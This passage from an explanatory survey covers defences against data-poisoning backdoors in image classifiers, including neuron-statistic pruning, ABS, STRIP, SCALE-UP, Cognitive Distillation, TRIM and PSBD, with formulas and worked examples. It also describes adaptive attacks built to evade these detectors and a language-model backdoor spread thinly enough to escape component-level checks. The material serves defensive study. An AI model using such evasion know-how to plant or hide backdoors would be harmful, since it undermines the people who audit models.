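where p is the distribution of the neuron's values. Among all distributions with the same variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy. The defender rescales each neuron's values to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A perfect bell curve then has an entropy of about 1.42, and a mixture of two separate groups has less. The method flags a neuron whose entropy lies more than u standard deviations below the average for its layer, with u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and u = 4 for Tiny ImageNet.

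Someone who has only the trained model and some clean images never sees the second group. But many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each neuron's values and store the average and variance from training for later use. If the training data contained poison, the stored figures for a backdoor neuron include its effect. The defender runs clean images through the network, calculates the average μ and variance σ² for each neuron, and compares them with the stored μ_BN and σ_BN². The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

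D = log(σ_BN / σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_BN)²) / (2σ_BN²) − ½

D is 0 when the two agree. Here the method flags neurons whose D is unusually high for their layer.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 10% of the training set is poisoned and a layer has 64 neurons, one of which is a backdoor neuron. The backdoor neuron's values average 0 for clean examples and 6 for poisoned ones, with a variance of 1 in both groups. The combined average is 0.6 and the combined variance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² = 4.24. After rescaling, the neuron's entropy is about 1.02.

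Suppose the other 63 neurons in the layer have an average entropy of 1.40 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Including the backdoor neuron changes the layer's average to 1.394 and its standard deviation to 0.051. The threshold is then 1.394 − 3 × 0.051, or about 1.24, and the backdoor neuron falls well below it.

For a defender with only clean images, μ = 0, σ² = 1, μ_BN = 0.6 and σ_BN² = 4.24. This gives D = 0.38, compared with about 0 for an ordinary neuron. (Real values would differ somewhat, because batch normalisation averages over every position in the image instead of keeping the largest value.)

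At a poisoning rate of 1%, the same neuron has an entropy of 1.32, just below the threshold, which is now 1.33, and D drops to 0.02. The trigger affects the neuron as strongly as before, but so few examples contain it that it barely changes the statistics.

### What pruning the flagged neurons achieves

Zheng and colleagues use these statistics to repair a model by pruning the flagged neurons, setting their weights to zero. They do not flag training examples. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the seven attacks they tested had success rates between 93.9% and 100% before pruning. Pruning by entropy reduced these to between 0.6% and 8.9%, and pruning by the stored statistics to between 0.6% and 7.0%. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. They claim success rates below 1% throughout, but their table has higher figures for three of the seven attacks with entropy and five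 with the stored statistics.

Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection in a window, was the hardest attack to remove. On Tiny ImageNet, pruning by entropy reduced its success rate on triggered images from 80.6% to 17.1%, and pruning by the stored statistics reduced it to 23.8%. No other attack on that dataset exceeded 1.6% after pruning. Zheng and colleagues suspect that Refool's two groups of values lie closer together. The version that uses clean images worked with only ten images against three of the attacks on CIFAR-10, and its calculation took 0.39 seconds with 500 images.

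These results show that the flagged neurons mattered to the backdoor, but not how many of them were backdoor neurons or how many backdoor neurons the method missed.

### From a neuron to the training examples

A defender who has found a backdoor neuron can use its activation values to separate poisoned training data from clean data. In the invented example, flagging values above 3 would identify 99.9% of the poisoned data and wrongly flag 0.1% of the clean data. Zheng and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it.

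A method called NONE, also from 2022, takes this step. Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *Training with More Confidence*, begin with a geometric argument. A patch trigger sets certain pixels to fixed values and leaves the rest alone. Whatever image the attacker starts from, the result lies on the same flat surface in the space of all possible images, namely the images that have those values in those pixels. If the backdoor works on every image, the network must assign this whole surface to the target class. They argue that networks produce such flat regions when their neurons work almost entirely on one side of the ReLU function, where it is a straight line. NONE therefore looks for neurons that are nearly always positive:

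1. Train the network and record every neuron's value for every training example.
2. Mark a neuron as compromised if its value is at least 0 for a share θ of the examples. Wang and colleagues set θ to 0.95.
3. Split the values of each compromised neuron into a low and a high group, at the point that makes the groups compact and far apart.
4. Treat the low group as clean, and calculate its average μ and standard deviation σ.
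5. Remove every example in the high group whose value a satisfies |a − μ| / σ ≥ λ, where λ is a limit set in advance.
6. Reset the compromised neurons to new starting weights and continue training.

The rule in step 2 makes sense only for pre-activations, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The rule also selects different neurons from the entropy method. The backdoor neuron in the invented example is positive for only about 55% of the training examples, so NONE would not select it, even though its two groups are easy to separate.

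Wang and colleagues tested NONE's removal step, which doesn't use a clean reference set, on CIFAR-10 with three network designs and two attacks. For BadNets, precision was between 99.60% and 99.96% and the true positive rate between 99.64% and 100%. For the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, both were 100% on two of the networks, and on the third precision was 98.80% and the true positive rate 99.20%. If the poisoning rate was 5%, as in their other BadNets tests on this dataset, NONE removed 2,498 of the 2,500 BadNets images and about four clean ones when the network was ResNet18.

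Wang and colleagues tested more attacks and datasets but evaluated only the finished model. On average, NONE lowered the attack success rate from 93.34% to 1.91%, while Activation Clustering in the same tests left it at 45.45%. NONE worked less well against larger triggers. On CIFAR-10 images, which measure 32 by 32 pixels, the attack success rate after the defence was 1.1% for a trigger of 3 by 3 pixels, 5.2% for 9 by 9, 32.3% for 15 by 15 and 99.8% for 20 by 20. Wang and colleagues consider such large triggers impractical because a person would notice them. This assumes that someone looks at the images, but a defender with a million images uses an automatic filter to avoid having to do so.

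NONE also reduces accuracy when the training data is clean, because it resets neurons in every run. The drop was 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 to 5.4 points on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Entropy and NONE both need poisoned examples to activate the backdoor neuron. A defender who has downloaded a finished model has no such examples, so the neuron may never reach the value that switches the backdoor on. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) solves this by setting the neuron's value directly. ABS stands for artificial brain stimulation, after the medical technique of applying a current to part of a brain and observing the reaction.

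The defender needs the model and one clean image from each class. They run an image through the network, pick a neuron, and step its value through a wide range while holding the other neurons in the layer at their values for that image. At each step they compute the rest of the network and record the score for every class. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that has the value 20 for an ordinary picture of an aeroplane. When the defender raises it to about 70, the score for "car" jumps from 0.1 to 1.2 and the prediction changes. The same peak appears whichever image the defender starts from, because a trigger has to work on any image.

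To compare neurons, let Z_c(x) be the score for class c when the neuron has the value x, and z_c the score before the intervention. ABS calculates

lift(c) = min over images [ max over x of Z_c(x) − z_c ]

neuron's score = largest lift − second-largest lift

The minimum runs over the images that don't already belong to class c, so a neuron that affects only some of them gets a low lift. Subtracting the second-largest lift filters out neurons that represent a feature several classes share. In one CIFAR-10 network, a backdoor neuron and an ordinary neuron both strongly raised the score for class 0, but the ordinary neuron also raised the score for class 7 by a similar amount.

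With ReLU neurons, each curve Z_c(x) consists of straight segments, so a program could calculate it exactly. But the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and the exact calculation took hours on complex models. ABS instead samples points along the curve and adds more wherever three neighbouring points do not lie on a line. It also staggers the points between classes, so it is less likely to miss a narrow peak.

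A peak alone does not prove a backdoor, since it may occur at an activation value that no image can produce. In a network for handwritten digits, the curve of one ordinary neuron looked much like that of a backdoor neuron. But no image in the data raised the ordinary neuron's activation above 1.8, which was too low to affect the output, while a poisoned image raised the backdoor neuron's activation to 10.4.

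ABS therefore takes the ten neurons with the highest scores and tries to construct a trigger for each. It adjusts the pixels and outline of a patch so that the patch raises the chosen neuron's activation, leaves the layer's other neurons unchanged, and covers no more than a set share of the image, usually 6%. The defender then pastes the patch onto clean images that weren't used to construct it. If the model now assigns most of them to the same class, it probably has a backdoor.

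### ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models

Liu and colleagues trained most of these models themselves, with poisoning rates of 1%, 9% or 50%. The triggers were coloured patches, faint patterns spread across the image and two Instagram filters. The table shows how often the best reconstructed trigger changed the prediction to the trigger's target label. Most results for backdoored models cover three models each.

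| Dataset | Backdoored models | Clean models | Lowest result, backdoored | Highest result, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92 | 80 | 90% | 80% |
| German traffic signs | 70 | 60 | 93% | 65% |
| ImageNet | 9 | 1 | 90% | 20% |
| Faces | 2 | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| Age from photographs | 1 | 1 | 100% | 38% |
| US traffic signs | 3 | 1 | 77% | 5% |

Every dataset has a gap between its clean and backdoored results, but no single threshold works for all of them, because the lowest backdoored result (77%) is below the highest clean one (80%). On CIFAR-10, one image per class makes ten images in total, so the gap between 80% and 90% is only about one image.

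The paper claims a detection rate above 90% in most cases, but its detection rates are averages of the success rates in the table, not the share of models that ABS identified correctly. It compares these averages with results for Neural Cleanse that are based on the number of models identified correctly. Neural Cleanse is an earlier method that looks for a class with an unusually small reconstructed trigger. Liu and colleagues also propose a final decision rule, which flags a model if a candidate neuron's result is an outlier among those of 100 randomly chosen neurons. They do not report how often this rule was right, so the paper gives no false positive rate.

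Some of the high results for clean models came from a shortcut the network had learned from its training data. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and the reconstructed patches resembled antlers. Pasting them onto other images made the network predict "deer", so the shortcut works like a trigger although nobody planted it. This was a bigger problem for attacks that affect only one source class. ABS found nine of ten such triggers in a backdoored network, but on clean networks its patch for "deer" succeeded 100% of the time.

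They also scanned 30 downloaded models whose history they didn't know. A reconstructed patch made one age-estimation model classify 88.1% of the test images as aged 25 to 32, while the highest result among the 14 other age models was 57%. They concluded that this model was suspicious or at least faulty. A scan took from about two minutes for a small CIFAR-10 network to five hours for a face recognition network with 2,622 classes.

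### Searching a dataset for a reconstructed trigger

ABS assumes the defender has no training data, and Liu and colleagues did not search any. As future work, they suggest checking whether a reconstructed pattern occurs in benign images of the target class, which would help to distinguish natural features such as antlers from a planted patch. A defender who has the training set could use a similar check to find the poisoned examples.

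ABS identifies the target class, so the defender would need to search only the images with that label. They could slide the reconstructed patch over each image and record the closest match, since ABS sometimes reconstructs a trigger in a different place from the original. An Instagram filter leaves no fixed pattern of pixels to match, but the defender could run the same images through the network and flag those that activate the neuron within the range where stimulation produced the peak. This resembles the removal step in NONE, except that the threshold comes from stimulation.

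Someone would still have to check the matches. A search for antlers would return many genuine deer, while a search for the yellow square would return stop signs labelled "speed limit". After a clean-label attack, the labels would look correct, so the only clue would be the same odd patch on many images.

### Whether a backdoor sits in a few neurons

All these methods assume that a small number of neurons carry the backdoor. The entropy method builds this assumption into its threshold. By Cantelli's inequality, at most one in ten of any set of values can lie three or more standard deviations below the average, so with u = 3 the method can never flag more than 10% of a layer. ABS makes the stronger assumption that stimulating a single neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor.

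For ordinary poisoning, the evidence mostly supports examining individual neurons. ABS examined ten candidate neurons per model, and on average between two and eight of them could each produce a trigger about as good as the best one. Triggers that Liu and colleagues constructed from several neurons together were no better. Wang and colleagues varied how many neurons NONE uses to pick out poisoned examples in an attack with many target classes. The attack success rate after the defence was 1.0% when NONE used the most suspicious 10% of neurons in each layer, 41.1% when it used 30%, and 71.8% when it used all of them, which suggests that most neurons contributed only noise.

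An attacker who also controls the training can try to spread the backdoor across more neurons. Liu and colleagues trained networks with an extra penalty that either evened out the activations within a layer or kept the activations for clean and triggered images close together. ABS still detected these backdoors, but it had to examine 40 candidate neurons instead of 10.

ABS did worse in a later test. In *CatchBackdoor* (2024), Jin, Chen and colleagues ran it against adversarial backdoor embedding, an attack designed to evade detectors, and it missed the attack on all seven network designs. Their own method follows a path of several neurons through the network instead of a single neuron. In each layer it selects the few neurons whose activations most affect the network's error on the input, then repeatedly adjusts the path to increase their influence. They call this fuzzing, after the software-testing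 technique of feeding a program altered inputs until it fails. They derive a trigger from the final path and add it to a set of images. If the model gives more than half of the images the same label, they conclude that it has a backdoor.

For the attack that ABS missed, between 75% and 91% of the images received the same label. A path with one neuron per layer did not give a high rate of matching labels for this attack, but a path with three per layer gave more than 65%. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that several neurons produce the backdoor jointly. Three per layer is still few, so the result is stronger evidence against the assumption behind ABS than against the general idea of a localised backdoor. The method did slightly worse than an existing detector on some clean-label attacks, and like ABS, it examines models rather than training examples.

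Even when a few neurons matter most, a defender may not find the right ones. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) ranks neurons by how much the real trigger changes their activations and checks how many of the top ones each defence identifies. RNP, an existing pruning method, did well on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs but found few of them on Tiny ImageNet. The paper's proposed method did well on all three.

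Work on language models uses the same assumption. *BadActs* (2024) pulls abnormal values of individual neurons back into their normal range, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) looks for critical neurons in chat models and prunes them. But *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes an attack on models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. In this attack, no single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) had a causal effect above 0.03, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary backdoor. Yet a simple classifier could perfectly separate triggered from clean inputs using one internal vector. A backdoor can therefore be too spread out to find by examining one component at a time and still show clearly in the activations as a whole.

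## Perturbing the input

A defender can also look for a backdoor without examining neurons, by altering an image and recording how the prediction changes. A prediction that barely changes is the warning sign, as it was with the blended handwritten 8 that carried a trigger. The attacker needs this stability because the trigger has to work on any stop sign, at any distance and in any light.

The best-known methods perturb the image in different ways. STRIP blends it with other images, SCALE-UP brightens it, and Cognitive Distillation deletes as much of it as possible without changing the model's output.

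### STRIP and the entropy of blended images

STRIP (strong intentional perturbation) blends the image under test with N images drawn at random from a clean reference set. Gao and colleagues mostly used N = 100. For each blend, the network gives a probability yᵢ for every class i, and the entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

The score of the image is the average over all its blends:

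H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N

The entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability. It is highest if all classes are equally likely, which gives 3.32 for ten classes. STRIP flags an image if H is at or below a threshold.

Suppose a network sorts signs into stop, speed limit and warning, and the defender blends each image with four others. The table shows invented probabilities for the three classes in that order.

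| Blend | Clean stop sign | Entropy | Stop sign with yellow square | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 1.38 | | 0.15 |

The first entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. With a threshold of 0.5, STRIP would flag only the sign with the yellow square.

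The score averages the uncertainty within each prediction and never compares one blend with another, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes. A network that put every blend in a different class with complete certainty would therefore score 0, just like a network controlled by a trigger. Simple images come closer to this case. Clean handwritten digits scored about 0.2 on average, compared with about 1 for clean CIFAR-10 images, which left less room for a threshold between clean and triggered digits.

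In the main tests, Gao and colleagues ran STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per trigger. They fitted a bell curve to the clean scores and used it to set the false positive rate in advance. On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, STRIP caught every triggered image at a false positive rate of 0.5%. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, it missed 1.1% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 2%, and 1.85% at a rate of 1%. The paper's claim that STRIP always missed less than 1% at a false positive rate of 1% is therefore not quite right.

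STRIP was designed to test new inputs. It needs the full class probabilities, which some online services do not return. On the traffic signs, ten blends per image were enough and added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds. Testing 50,000 training images with 100 blends each takes five million predictions but no further training.

### Triggers that do not survive blending

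A large trigger does not necessarily defeat STRIP. Gao and colleagues laid a picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image at 70% transparency, and STRIP still completely separated clean images from triggered ones. But the margin was narrow, as the lowest clean score was 0.0035 and the highest triggered score was 0.0024.

Subtler changes to the whole image are a bigger problem for STRIP, because the second picture it blends in can destroy them. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested STRIP on WaNet, which warps the image, and on ISSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. The AUROCs on CIFAR-10 were 0.475 and 0.498, no better than chance. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) ran STRIP on training images and reported an AUROC of 0.98 for a BadNets patch but 0.52 for an Instagram filter. For BadNets on German traffic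 signs, where Gao and colleagues had reported no errors, the AUROC was only 0.57. The two groups used different networks and may have used different triggers, so the original error rates are a poor guide to other set-ups.

STRIP also assumes that the trigger works on every kind of image. If the yellow square works only on stop signs, blending in a yield sign may weaken the features the trigger depends on. Gao and colleagues built such a backdoor on CIFAR-10 with seven source classes and concluded that a defender without triggered examples could not reliably detect it. Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.617 for a similar attack.

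An attacker who knows about STRIP can train the network to be uncertain about blended images. Gao and colleagues poisoned 600 images, blended each of them with ten clean ones, and gave the blends random labels. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, and the scores of clean and triggered images became similar. But the clean scores all rose above 3.0, close to the maximum for ten classes. A defender who checks the clean reference set would notice a problem with the model, but could no longer tell which images contain the trigger.

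### SCALE-UP and brighter pixels

SCALE-UP multiplies every pixel value by a series of factors. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and anything that would exceed 1 becomes 1, so the image grows brighter and loses detail. The score is the scaled prediction consistency (SPC), the share of factors at which the original label survives:

SPC(x) = (number of factors n for which n·x gets the same label as x) / (number of factors)

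Guo and colleagues give 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 as an example set of factors. A clean stop sign might keep its label at factor 3 and lose it at all the others, for a score of 0.2. A stop sign with the yellow square might keep the label "speed limit" up to factor 9, for a score of 0.8. The method flags an image whose score exceeds a threshold. With five factors the score has only six possible values, so the defender cannot adjust the threshold very finely.

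SCALE-UP builds on an earlier finding that brightening a trigger does not weaken it and may even strengthen it. A defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so SCALE-UP brightens the whole image. In a network trained without poison, confidence in the original prediction fell as the images got brighter, whether or not they contained the trigger. In a backdoored network, it fell for clean images but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones. The stability therefore comes from what the network has learned rather than from the trigger alone.

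Guo and colleagues also give a proof that triggered images keep the target label at every factor. The proof treats the network as a kernel regression, a simpler model that predicts from the labels of nearby training examples, and it applies in the limit where there are as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Most attacks poison a far smaller share of the data. Guo and colleagues extend the conclusion to networks that overfit the poisoned examples, so their argument depends more on the experiments than on the proof.

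The method has two versions. The data-free version uses the score as it stands. Some classes keep their labels under brightening more often than others, however, which leads to false alarms. The data-limited version corrects for this with a few clean images per class, 100 in the main tests. It calculates the average μ and standard deviation σ of their scores and adjusts the score of a new image according to its predicted class:

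adjusted score = SPC(x) − μ/σ

This differs from the usual standard score, (SPC(x) − μ)/σ. Guo and colleagues also rescale the two terms so that neither dominates.

Both versions of SCALE-UP were designed for new inputs and need only the predicted labels, less than STRIP needs. Over six attacks on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 0.928 without clean data and 0.933 with it. On Tiny ImageNet it was 0.905 and 0.909, so the clean images helped little on average. They helped more with the VGG-19 network, where the AUROC for ISSBA rose from 0.767 to 0.836. SCALE-UP also detected WaNet, with an AUROC of at least 0.918 on CIFAR-10. Its lowest AUROC on that dataset was 0.816, for a clean-label attack that spreads a faint pattern over the whole image.

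### When brightening erases the trigger

In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) applied the SPC score to training images and examined its mistakes. Some poisoned images lost the target label because brightening had erased the trigger. Suppose the yellow square has values of 0.95 for red, 0.85 for green and 0.15 for blue. At factor 3, red and green reach the maximum of 1 and blue rises to 0.45, so the square is pale yellow. From factor 7 on, all three values are 1 and the square is white, so the trigger disappears if its surroundings have also turned white. In one of their examples, a pattern blended into a CIFAR-10 image had practically vanished at factor 7. For the blended attack as a whole, the scores of clean and poisoned images were indistinguishable.

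Some clean images have the opposite problem and keep their label when their pixel values are multiplied. A black car with pixel values around 0.02 only reaches 0.22 at factor 11, so it stays dark against a white background. A few images turned completely white and still kept their label, presumably because the network happened to assign blank images to that class.

Pal and colleagues address both problems with a mask m, which keeps the part of the image where the trigger is likely to be, and a small shift τ, which darkens the pixels so that they take longer to reach the maximum:

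x′ = (x − τ) ⊙ m

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Each factor contributes +1 if the scaled version of x′ keeps the label of the original image and −1 otherwise, and the score is the average. The mask hides most of the black car, so the scaled versions should no longer keep its label.

The defender knows neither the right mask nor which examples are poisoned, so the method solves two linked optimisation problems. One finds the mask that best preserves the predictions of the suspected examples when the program brightens them. The other divides the training set so that the examples marked as clean have the lowest possible total score. Marking an example as clean lowers this total only if its score is negative, so the natural dividing line is zero. The defender does not have to choose a threshold or supply clean images.

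SCALE-UP has other limits that a mask does not remove. Guo and colleagues warn that detection may fall sharply if the network has only partly learned the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, the backdoor worked on fewer than 70% of triggered images. The AUROC was above 0.95 for the images on which it worked and above 0.8 for all triggered images. They also found that the method can fail on simple datasets such as handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They suspect that the network also overfits the clean images in these datasets, which makes its predictions on them as stable as those on triggered images.

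### Cognitive Distillation and the smallest sufficient part

Cognitive Distillation, the method of Huang and colleagues, searches for the smallest part of an image that still produces the same output. It gives every pixel a mask value between 0, which deletes the pixel, and 1, which keeps it. The search minimises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β TV(m)

where the altered image is

x′ = x ⊙ m + (1 − m) ⊙ δ

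Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The first term is small when the model's output f is the same for the altered image as for the original. The second is small when the mask keeps little of the image. The third, the total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, so that the mask consists of smooth areas rather than isolated dots. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

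The search fills the deleted pixels with a random colour δ, which changes at every step. If it made them black instead, an important black pixel would look the same as a deleted one.

The suspicion score is ‖m‖₁, the sum of the mask values, and low scores are suspicious. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. If the network needs only a 3 × 3 pixel trigger, the mask can keep those nine pixels and delete the rest, for a score of 9. If the network needs 300 pixels of a clean image, each at a mask value of 0.8, the score is 240.

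Huang and colleagues propose the method for both training examples and new inputs. It needs the model's weights because the search calculates how each mask value affects the output. This output can be the class scores or the activations of the last convolutional layer, and the class scores worked better on average. For new inputs, the defender sets the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations below the average score of some clean images. For training data, they suggest flagging scores far below the average or median of the whole dataset, which requires no clean images, but the defender must still choose the cutoff.

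### Small masks for large triggers

Huang and colleagues tested eight attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, including WaNet and the Instagram filter. The masks were still small for all eight, apparently because the network had learned to rely on only part of each trigger.

They checked this by building new attacks that kept the trigger only where the mask value exceeded 0.05 and restored the original pixels elsewhere. They retrained on these simplified images and tested with the full trigger. The simplified triggers covered about 40% of the image instead of 100%, but the attack success rates hardly changed, and rose slightly for WaNet and two other attacks. Although 40% of an image is still a large area, many of its mask values can be low, so their sum remains small.

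The average AUROC on the training set was 0.96 across 14 combinations of attack and dataset, 11 of which used CIFAR-10. The result for each combination was averaged over six network designs. The lowest was 0.89 for an attack that changes the style of the whole image. On test images the average was 0.95, but the AUROC for the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues was 0.85, down from 0.99 on the training set. Detection remained good at poisoning rates between 1% and 10%, apart from a slight decline for four attacks above 5%. Huang and colleagues also tried three kinds of adaptive attack and found that evading detection even partially made the attack either less successful or less stealthy.

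Some clean images also need only a small mask, because the network has learned a shortcut. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and took the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks for each attribute. For the gender classifier, blond hair and heavy makeup were much more common in this group than in the full dataset. These images are false positives for a defender looking for poison, like the deer antlers that ABS reconstructed as a trigger, but a dataset owner may still want to see them because they reveal a bias in the data.

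### Removing one region at a time

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reverses the test with a method called TRIM, which looks for the one change that does alter the prediction. A segmentation program divides the image into regions such as objects, parts of objects and patches of texture. TRIM removes one region at a time, fills the gap with plausible content and runs the model again. If replacing the yellow square changes the prediction from "speed limit" to "stop", the square is suspicious.

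Removing the stop sign would also change the prediction, so TRIM ignores regions that cover more than 25% of the image. It stores the features of regions it has examined, which saves work when the same trigger or background appears again. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, only about 10% of regions still needed testing.

TRIM screens new inputs and needs only predicted labels, not a clean reference set. In tests with several unusual trigger types, its false positive rate was between 2.9% and 6.2%. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy replaced the suspicious regions, the attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 3.3% for a BadNets patch. After replacement, the rate was still 16.3% for an attack that gives every image its own trigger, because such patterns are harder to isolate and rarely match a stored one.

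If an image contains two triggers and either is enough to produce the target label, removing one does not change the prediction. TRIM still reduced the attack's success rate to 3.5% in one test with two triggers, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do not claim that this holds for other combinations. The main comparison also used triggers of only 3 by 3 pixels, even for the blended attack, so it gives little evidence about patterns that cover the whole image.

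Testing a large training set this way could be slow. Filling one gap in a high-resolution image with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) took 5.87 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, filling one gap in each of 50,000 images would take more than three days. A simpler program that copies colours from neighbouring pixels took 0.02 seconds.

Abbasi and colleagues report that removing suspicious regions also works against patch triggers in object detectors, which locate several objects in one image. For triggers that work only from certain angles, they point to comparisons across image scales or successive video frames.

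### Why random noise is a weaker test

Random noise is an even simpler disturbance, but it works less well. When Guo and colleagues replaced the brightening in SCALE-UP with increasing amounts of noise, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 dropped from 0.928 to 0.724. The AUROC was still 0.939 for a BadNets patch, but 0.497 for WaNet and 0.421 for ISSBA. They suspect that noise damages the faint patterns of WaNet and ISSBA. Predictions that are stable under one disturbance may therefore change under another, so a defender who tests only one can miss a whole type of trigger.

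Clean images also differ in how much noise they can withstand, for reasons unrelated to backdoors. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) measured how much noise it takes to change a network's original prediction more than half the time. Typical members of a class withstood more noise than unusual ones, whether the noise was added to the input or to the activations. A typical photograph of a horse may therefore look stable because it resembles many other horses in the training set.

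Very strong input noise makes the prediction independent of the image. Ren and colleagues tested such noise on ten backdoored CIFAR-100 networks and found that the predictions did not concentrate on the target class. When they added the noise to the activations instead, most predictions went to the target. Their explanation is that input noise can produce only activations that some input can cause, while noise added inside the network does not have this restriction.

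## Perturbing the network

A defender can also perturb the network instead of the image. Brightening an image can erase a trigger because pixels have a maximum value, but weights and activations have no such limit. Perturbing the network requires full access to it, which anyone who has just trained it on the suspect data already has.

PSBD switches off random neurons, IBD-PSC amplifies whole layers, and both score each image. BAN and head random probing use similar disturbances to assess the whole model.

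### Dropout and the drift of clean images

Dropout switches off a random selection of a layer's neurons by setting their outputs to zero. If h is the list of outputs, the next layer receives

h′ = h ⊙ m

where each entry of m is 0 with probability p, the dropout rate, and 1 otherwise. Developers normally use dropout during training, so that the network does not come to depend on a few neurons, and turn it off afterwards. PSBD (prediction shift backdoor detection) does the opposite. Li and colleagues trained a network on the suspect data without dropout and turned it on when the network classified the training images.

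They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. They ran each image through the network k = 3 times, with different neurons switched off each time, and counted how often the predicted class differed from the prediction without dropout. The shift ratio is the share of passes in which this happened:

σ = (passes in which the predicted class changed) / (number of images × k)

Clean images changed class more often as the dropout rate rose. At a certain rate, σ was about 0.8 for clean images and still close to 0 for poisoned ones, for both a BadNets patch and WaNet. Almost all the clean images that changed class moved to the attacker's target class. In the traffic example, the model would relabel ordinary stop signs and warning signs as speed limit signs, while a stop sign with a yellow square would keep its "speed limit" label.

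Some drift also occurs without a backdoor. In a network trained on clean data, about 60% of the clean images that changed class went to the same class. But images with the trigger changed class about as often as images without it, so the difference between the two groups comes from the poisoned training.

### The PSBD score

Some clean images keep their label under dropout even though the network becomes much less confident in it. The score therefore uses confidence instead of labels. Let c be the class that the network predicts without dropout, P_c(x) its confidence in that class, and P_c,i(x) its confidence in the same class on the i-th pass with dropout. The prediction shift uncertainty is

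PSU(x) = P_c(x) − (P_c,1(x) + … + P_c,k(x)) / k

A low PSU is suspicious because it means the prediction changed little when many neurons were disabled. The paper's abstract describes PSU as a variance, but the formula measures a drop in confidence.

If the dropout rate is too low, clean images keep their labels too, and if it is too high, poisoned images may lose theirs. The defender cannot measure σ for the poisoned images because finding them is the aim. Li and colleagues instead compare the clean reference set with the whole training set. They choose the rate at which σ for the reference set is near 0.8 and exceeds σ for the training set by the largest margin.

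This works because the training set is a mixture. If a share ρ of it is poisoned, and clean training images change class as often as reference images do, then

σ_reference − σ_training = ρ (σ_clean − σ_poisoned)

With 10% poison and shift ratios of 0.8 and 0, the gap is 0.08. With 1% poison it is only 0.008, about the size of the random error expected from the 2,500 reference images used for CIFAR-10. The gap then gives little guidance, so the choice depends mostly on the target of 0.8. PSBD still found 98.2% of the poisoned images in one attack with 1% poison.

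The defender then calculates the PSU of every reference image and sets the threshold at the 25th percentile of these values.

The table shows invented numbers for two images, with three passes each.

| | Clean stop sign | Stop sign with yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without dropout | stop, 0.98 | speed limit, 0.99 |
| Confidence in that class, pass 1 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Pass 2 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
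| Pass 3 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| Average with dropout | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| PSU | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation over the passes | 0.008 | 0.028 |

If the 25th percentile of the reference set is 0.60, PSBD flags the sign with the yellow square and keeps the other.

### Detection rate, false alarms and cost

Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, PSBD had an average true positive rate of 99.4% and an average false positive rate of 13.6%. At these rates, in a training set of 50,000 images with 10% poison, it would flag 4,970 poisoned images and 6,120 clean ones, so more than half of the flagged images would be clean.

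The threshold is the main reason for the false alarms. Li and colleagues describe it as roughly the share of clean data that the defender is willing to lose, which would be 25%. The measured false alarm rate is lower, probably because the network is more confident about images it has trained on, so their confidence has further to fall. Because the threshold is a percentile, some images always lie below it, so PSBD, like spectral signatures, would flag part of even a clean dataset.

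The method needs no training beyond the first network. Testing 50,000 training images and 2,500 reference images at nine dropout rates, with three passes per image at each rate, takes about 1.5 million passes, compared with five million for STRIP.

Li and colleagues also simulated an attacker who controls the training and penalises the network when clean images have a high PSU. The selection rule then gave a dropout rate of 0.8 instead of 0.7, and the TPR stayed at 96.7% or higher. However, they applied the penalty only once every 50 training steps, so an attacker who applied it more often might do better.

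### Why the spread of predictions was not enough

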